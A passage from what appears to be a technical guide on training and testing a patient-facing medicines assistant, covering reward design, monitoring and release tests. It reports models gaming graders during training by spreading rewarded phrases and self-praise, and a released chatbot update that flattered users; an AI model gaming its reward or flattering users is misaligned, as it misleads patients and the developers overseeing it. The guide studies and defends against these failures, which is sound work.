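| HealthBench | Phrases that bless the user | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |

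Within each set of questions, the features most common in good answers spread first. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the pattern is worrying for the medicines assistant. "As stated in the formulary" will be more common in correct answers, so if the grader wrongly rewards that phrase, it could spread early. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to spread, so the main run could still develop reward gaming that didn't appear in the pilot.

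Training on HealthBench without a planted fault raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words, and fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent to find the starting point from the training logs. It had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, identified a likely shortcut, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it began to spread. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average over the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six entirely.

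Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted shortcut, so this comparison doesn't show how the agent would handle several at once or how often it would raise a false alarm. The medicines assistant's developers can still apply the method by hand. At every fourth checkpoint, they put the highest-scoring new answers beside the starting model's answers to the same questions and list whatever has become more common in the new ones.

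### When a new reward weakens the others

A change to the reward can cause problems even if each grader works as intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery specifically.

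The full but dangerous answer and the bare refusal from the earlier comparison of weights show how this can happen with a weighted sum. With a safety weight of 0.5, the refusal scores 0.50 and the dangerous answer 0.45. If the developers then give patients' ratings a quarter of the total weight and reduce the other weights in proportion, the order can reverse. With patient ratings of 0.9 for the dangerous answer and 0.2 for the refusal, the dangerous answer scores 0.56 and the refusal 0.43.

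A safety gate would stop that answer, but not one that reassures a patient more than the evidence justifies. The medicines assistant's developers therefore don't train on patients' ratings. They use thumbs-down ratings to choose answers for a pharmacist to review, and they test any new reward in a pilot run before adding it.

### Warning signs and repairs

The pharmacists' labels and rubrics describe answers the model wrote before training, so they become less useful as the policy changes. Every 100 steps, the developers give two pharmacists 100 recent answers. Half are the highest-scoring, a quarter are ones the two graders disagree on, and a quarter are random. The developers need the random answers to estimate the overall error rate, because they chose the others for possible problems.

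If the pharmacists find a fault, the developers correct the grader or rubric and return to a checkpoint from before the fault spread, because continuing from the latest one would mean training the fault out of the policy. They also regrade the older checkpoints, because scores under the old and new rubrics aren't comparable.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score rises but the second grader's doesn't | The policy is exploiting the training grader's mistakes | Collect new expert labels on recent high-scoring answers, then correct or replace the grader |
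| Both graders' scores rise but pharmacists prefer older answers | The rubrics omit something important | Ask the pharmacists what got worse, revise the rubrics and repeat the test on edited answers |
| Answers keep getting longer | Most of the points reward including something | Add criteria for faults, group related criteria and penalise unnecessary length |
| A phrase or format spreads through the high-scoring answers | The grader favours it | Remove it from some answers and grade them again. If the scores fall, correct the grader |
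| The policy abstains on questions it used to answer correctly | The error penalty is too high, or the grader fails too many right answers | Measure the false-fail rate again, then correct the grader or lower the penalty |
| Most groups contain answers with equal rewards | The questions are too easy or too hard | Change the mix of questions or sample more answers to each |
| General test scores fall by more than their normal variation | The questions are too narrow, or the reward model can't judge them | Filter the questions, add general examples and return to an earlier checkpoint |
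| Behaviour changes after the developers add a reward | The new reward has weakened the others | Remove it, fit the weights again and repeat the pilot run |

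## Testing the trained model before release

The developers of the medicines assistant chose a checkpoint because it did well on their own checks, and they have revised the reward several times after reading the results. Before release, they need an *acceptance test* that shares no questions, criteria or grader with training.

Pharmacists who had no part in the training set collect new test questions from patients. The developers also keep 50 medicines out of training, because rewording a training question about ibuprofen and ramipril doesn't make it new. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its latest flagship model, building several of its alignment tests only after training had finished, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

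The same pharmacists write the criteria without seeing the training rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge measured both a gain on criteria like those used in training and a loss of appropriateness, so a new grader alone wouldn't have revealed the loss.

The grader has to be new as well. In the same experiment, a judge from the training grader's model family passed answers that an unrelated judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards. A related grader can therefore become more lenient towards the model it is meant to test.

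### Separate results for each kind of question

Here are invented results for two candidate models. A reply counts as right if it does what the developers want for that kind of question, for example by putting the emergency instruction first when the question is dangerous.

| Kind of question | Questions | First candidate right | Second candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,000 | 88% | 94% |
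| Unanswerable from its sources | 400 | 85% | 88% |
| Dangerous | 300 | 99% | 84% |
| Out of scope | 300 | 90% | 95% |
| All | 2,000 | 89% | 91% |

The second candidate has the better average, but it mishandles 48 dangerous questions, while the first mishandles only 3. Weighting the groups by real traffic would make the average even less useful, because if one question in 200 is dangerous, a 15-point drop on those questions lowers the average by less than 0.1 points.

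Published averages can hide similar gaps. When *InclusionMed* tested models on clinicians' questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored almost the same on medical understanding (59.5 and 59.9), but very differently on safety and ethics (21.0 and 49.1).

### False answers against answer rate

A model that answers more questions will usually give more false answers, so the developers plot the number of false answers against the number of questions answered. If the model states its confidence, a program sorts the answers from most to least confident and counts the false ones as it lowers the confidence cutoff. If the model takes an accuracy target in its prompt, the developers repeat the test at several targets. A model trained with one fixed λ gives only one point on the plot.

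The table shows this curve for two more invented models on answerable questions. The scores are right answers minus λ times false answers, per 100 questions.

| Answer rate | False answers, A | False answers, B | Score with λ = 1, A / B | Score with λ = 9, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 48 / 46 | 40 / 30 |
| 70% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 65 / 63 | 45 / 35 |
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 |
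| 90% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 72 / 76 | 0 / 20 |
| 100% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 68 / 76 | −60 / −20 |

B is more accurate when both models answer every question (88% correct, against 84% for A). But when λ is 9, A is better, because its best score is 45 and B's is 35.

The false-answer rate can mislead too, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. If A answers 70% of questions and B answers 90%, A has the lower rate, 2.5% against 7.0%, but B scores 11 points more with λ at 1.

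The curves cross at an answer rate of 80%. A suits an assistant that can send many patients to a pharmacist, and B suits one that has to answer nearly every question.

### Weighting errors by severity

These scores still treat every false answer alike, so pharmacists grade each error from a test of 1,000 questions. A is set to answer 70% of the questions and B is set to answer 90%.

| Severity | Weight | Errors, A | Errors, B |
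|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as wrong storage advice | 1 | 15 | 60 |
| Moderate, such as the wrong time of day for a tablet | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Severe, such as a dangerous dose | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Total errors | | 25 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 475 | 250 |

B makes almost three times as many errors but does about half as much weighted harm, so weighting the errors reverses the ranking. The weights are a matter of judgement, but pharmacists don't need to agree on an exact weight for severe errors. With the weight for moderate errors fixed at 10, the models tie when a severe error counts as much as 25 minor ones. If pharmacists agree that a dangerous dose is worse than that, B does less weighted harm.

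The weighted totals depend heavily on five severe errors, though. If the two models were equally likely to make severe errors, five errors would still split four to one or five to zero in more than a third of tests.

### How many questions rare harms need

If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no dangerous answers, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the dangerous-answer rate, which is roughly 3/n.

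| Dangerous answers found | Upper bound, 300 questions | Upper bound, 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

With 100,000 questions a month, 500 of them dangerous, a 1% failure rate on the dangerous ones would mean five failures a month, and a 0.1% rate would mean one every two months. The developers therefore enlarge the dangerous group from 300 questions to 3,000. A pharmacist needs 100 hours to mark the answers at two minutes each.

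A small audit can easily miss a real problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, of 100 random cases from an early version of its AI tool. Reviewers found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases with enough documentation to judge, which put the upper bound on the rate of unsafe advice at about 3%. Experts later reviewed 1,000 of a newer version's most serious alerts and judged 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but at a rate of 1.1%, an audit of 99 cases would find nothing a third of the time.

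Requiring zero failures in 3,000 questions can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail the test 78% of the time. A model would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. The developers could instead allow one failure in a test of about 4,700 questions, which gives the same upper bound of 0.1%.

Retrying makes the test easier to pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, but if the developers try ten such models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. They therefore test one candidate, and if it fails, they collect fresh questions for the next.

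### Asking the same question again

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two patients who ask the same question can get different answers. One model might always fail on the same 2% of questions, while another has a 2% chance of failing on any question. If the test samples one answer per question, both models have an expected failure rate of 2%. If it samples ten answers per question, the first model fails at least once on 2% of questions and the second on 18%.

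Fixing the first model requires better source entries or more training on particular subjects, while fixing the second requires checking every answer, for example with the program that compares doses with the formulary.

OpenAI uses a strict form of repeated sampling to test whether GPT-6 Astra can be tricked into giving unsafe help. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This rule is sensible for the question about drugging a flatmate, because someone who gets a refusal can ask again.

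Ten answers to each of 300 questions are no substitute for answers to 3,000 different questions, because more sampling won't reveal even a consistent failure on a subject the 300 questions leave out. Close variations on the same overdose question can miss failures in a similar way, so the pharmacists vary the medicine, the patient and the symptoms as well as the wording.

### Blind comparison with the starting model

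Pharmacists repeat the blind comparison they used to choose the checkpoint, again without a rubric. This time, the starting model gets the best general prompt the developers can write, so that they don't credit training with a gain the prompt alone would have produced.

If pharmacists prefer the new model in 55% of 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 60%, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The developers also ask the pharmacists which answer is safer, since a pharmacist might prefer an answer overall because it is clear, yet notice that it omits a warning.

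Testers can also compare the model's answers with experts' own. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those from the physicians and from older models. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, so the evidence would be stronger if an outside group repeated the evaluation.

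### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026 to test models on real clinicians' chats. Its 525 cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians wrote the criteria for each case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the set over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, so a score should not be read as the share of everyday questions that a model handles well.

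The original HealthBench no longer separates the best models clearly. The five models in OpenAI's comparison score between 55.8 and 58.3 on it, and OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling. *InclusionMed* dropped it for a similar reason after an independent run. The same five models are much further apart on HealthBench Professional.

| Model | Score before adjustment | Average characters | Length-adjusted score |
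|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |

The adjustment is zero at 2,000 characters. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so it loses about 3.5 points.

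This would catch the worst padding. A policy whose answers grew from 3,000 to 12,000 characters would lose a further 26 points, far more than the gain in coverage from the plain sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But it wouldn't catch an emergency instruction at the end of a 2,000-character answer. That length is about 300 words, which is long for a patient who only wants to know when to take the next tablet, so the medicines assistant needs its own neutral length.

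The adjustment doesn't protect against mistakes in running the test either. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The developers of the medicines assistant read 50 complete test records, including the prompts and the grader's marks, before they trust any total score.

*InclusionMed* reports an independent run of HealthBench Professional, with eight attempts per case and scores broken down by skill. Among the ten models with the highest overall InclusionMed scores, patient communication had the highest median score (69.1) and medical calculation the lowest (47.0). This suggests that a model can sound good to patients well before its arithmetic is reliable, which is a concern for an assistant that gives doses.

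A high score would still not justify releasing an assistant for patients, because the people asking the test questions are clinicians. *InclusionMed* reviewed 388 candidate benchmarks and ended up with none aimed mainly at patients and the public. For now, a team building such an assistant has to write most of its own test.

### What happened in Kenyan clinics

Developers can only find out whether a model's answers help anyone by studying the model in use, even when tests show that the answers are good. The best published evidence from use is for AI Consult, the Penda Health tool. It reads a patient's record in the background and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the visit, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. The tool uses GPT-4o, which was given no specialised training, with a prompt that includes local guidelines.

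Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda Health, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had the tool, AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in that group, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

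GPT-4.1's ratings of visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, considerably larger than the reduction the physicians found. This is another reason to have people mark an acceptance test.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial therefore didn't show that patients did better with the tool, but a modest benefit is still possible.

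Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged that clinicians with AI Consult wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Better decisions may have had little effect on the treatment failure rate because so few patients in either group had a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions.

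The experts also judged 4.2% of 1,000 red-alert outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but its advice went through a clinician before reaching the patient. The medicines assistant gives answers directly to patients, so there may be no one to catch a bad one.

Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red-alert advice, although experts rated 91.8% of it as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Penda had already found that clinicians started ignoring alerts when the tool showed too many, which supports the penalty for needless emergency instructions.

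### Release conditions for the medicines assistant

The developers and pharmacists write down the conditions before the test, so that nobody can change them after a disappointing result. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| 3,000 dangerous questions | Every answer gives the right emergency instruction in its first two sentences |
| 3,000 questions about doses and intervals | No dangerous dose gets past the program that checks it |
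| 1,000 other answerable questions | The model answers at least 75%, with less severity-weighted harm than the starting model |
| 500 unanswerable questions | It admits that the formulary doesn't settle the question in at least 90% of cases |
| 500 out-of-scope questions | It redirects at least 95% |
| 1,000 safe questions that sound alarming | It declines no more than 2% |
| 400 blind comparisons | Pharmacists prefer it to the starting model, with the whole confidence interval above 50% |

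The model must meet every condition before pharmacy staff use it for a month, checking each answer before a patient sees it. The developers then open it to 5% of patients and expand access only if the error rates do not rise.

After release, they monitor four things:

- Answer quality. Pharmacists read 200 random answers a week, plus every answer to a question that a separate classifier flags as a possible emergency. The random answers alone would include only about one dangerous question a week.
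- Changes in behaviour. A program tracks how often the assistant answers, abstains, redirects and refuses. A sudden change may mean that patients have started asking different questions.
- Blocked doses. If the dose checker starts stopping more answers, the developers look for a fault in the model or the formulary search.
- Reported harm. A pharmacist investigates each report within a day. A confirmed dangerous answer takes that type of question offline, and patients who ask it get the number of a pharmacy instead.

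OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT's health answers automatically and reports that the share flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. A fall of that size could be from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%, so the medicines assistant's developers track the rate itself. They also have pharmacists check a sample of unflagged answers, because the flagged rate would also fall if the monitor missed more errors.

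The developers repeat the acceptance test after any change to the model, its prompt or the formulary search. When a single formulary entry changes, they rerun the questions about that medicine before the new entry goes live.
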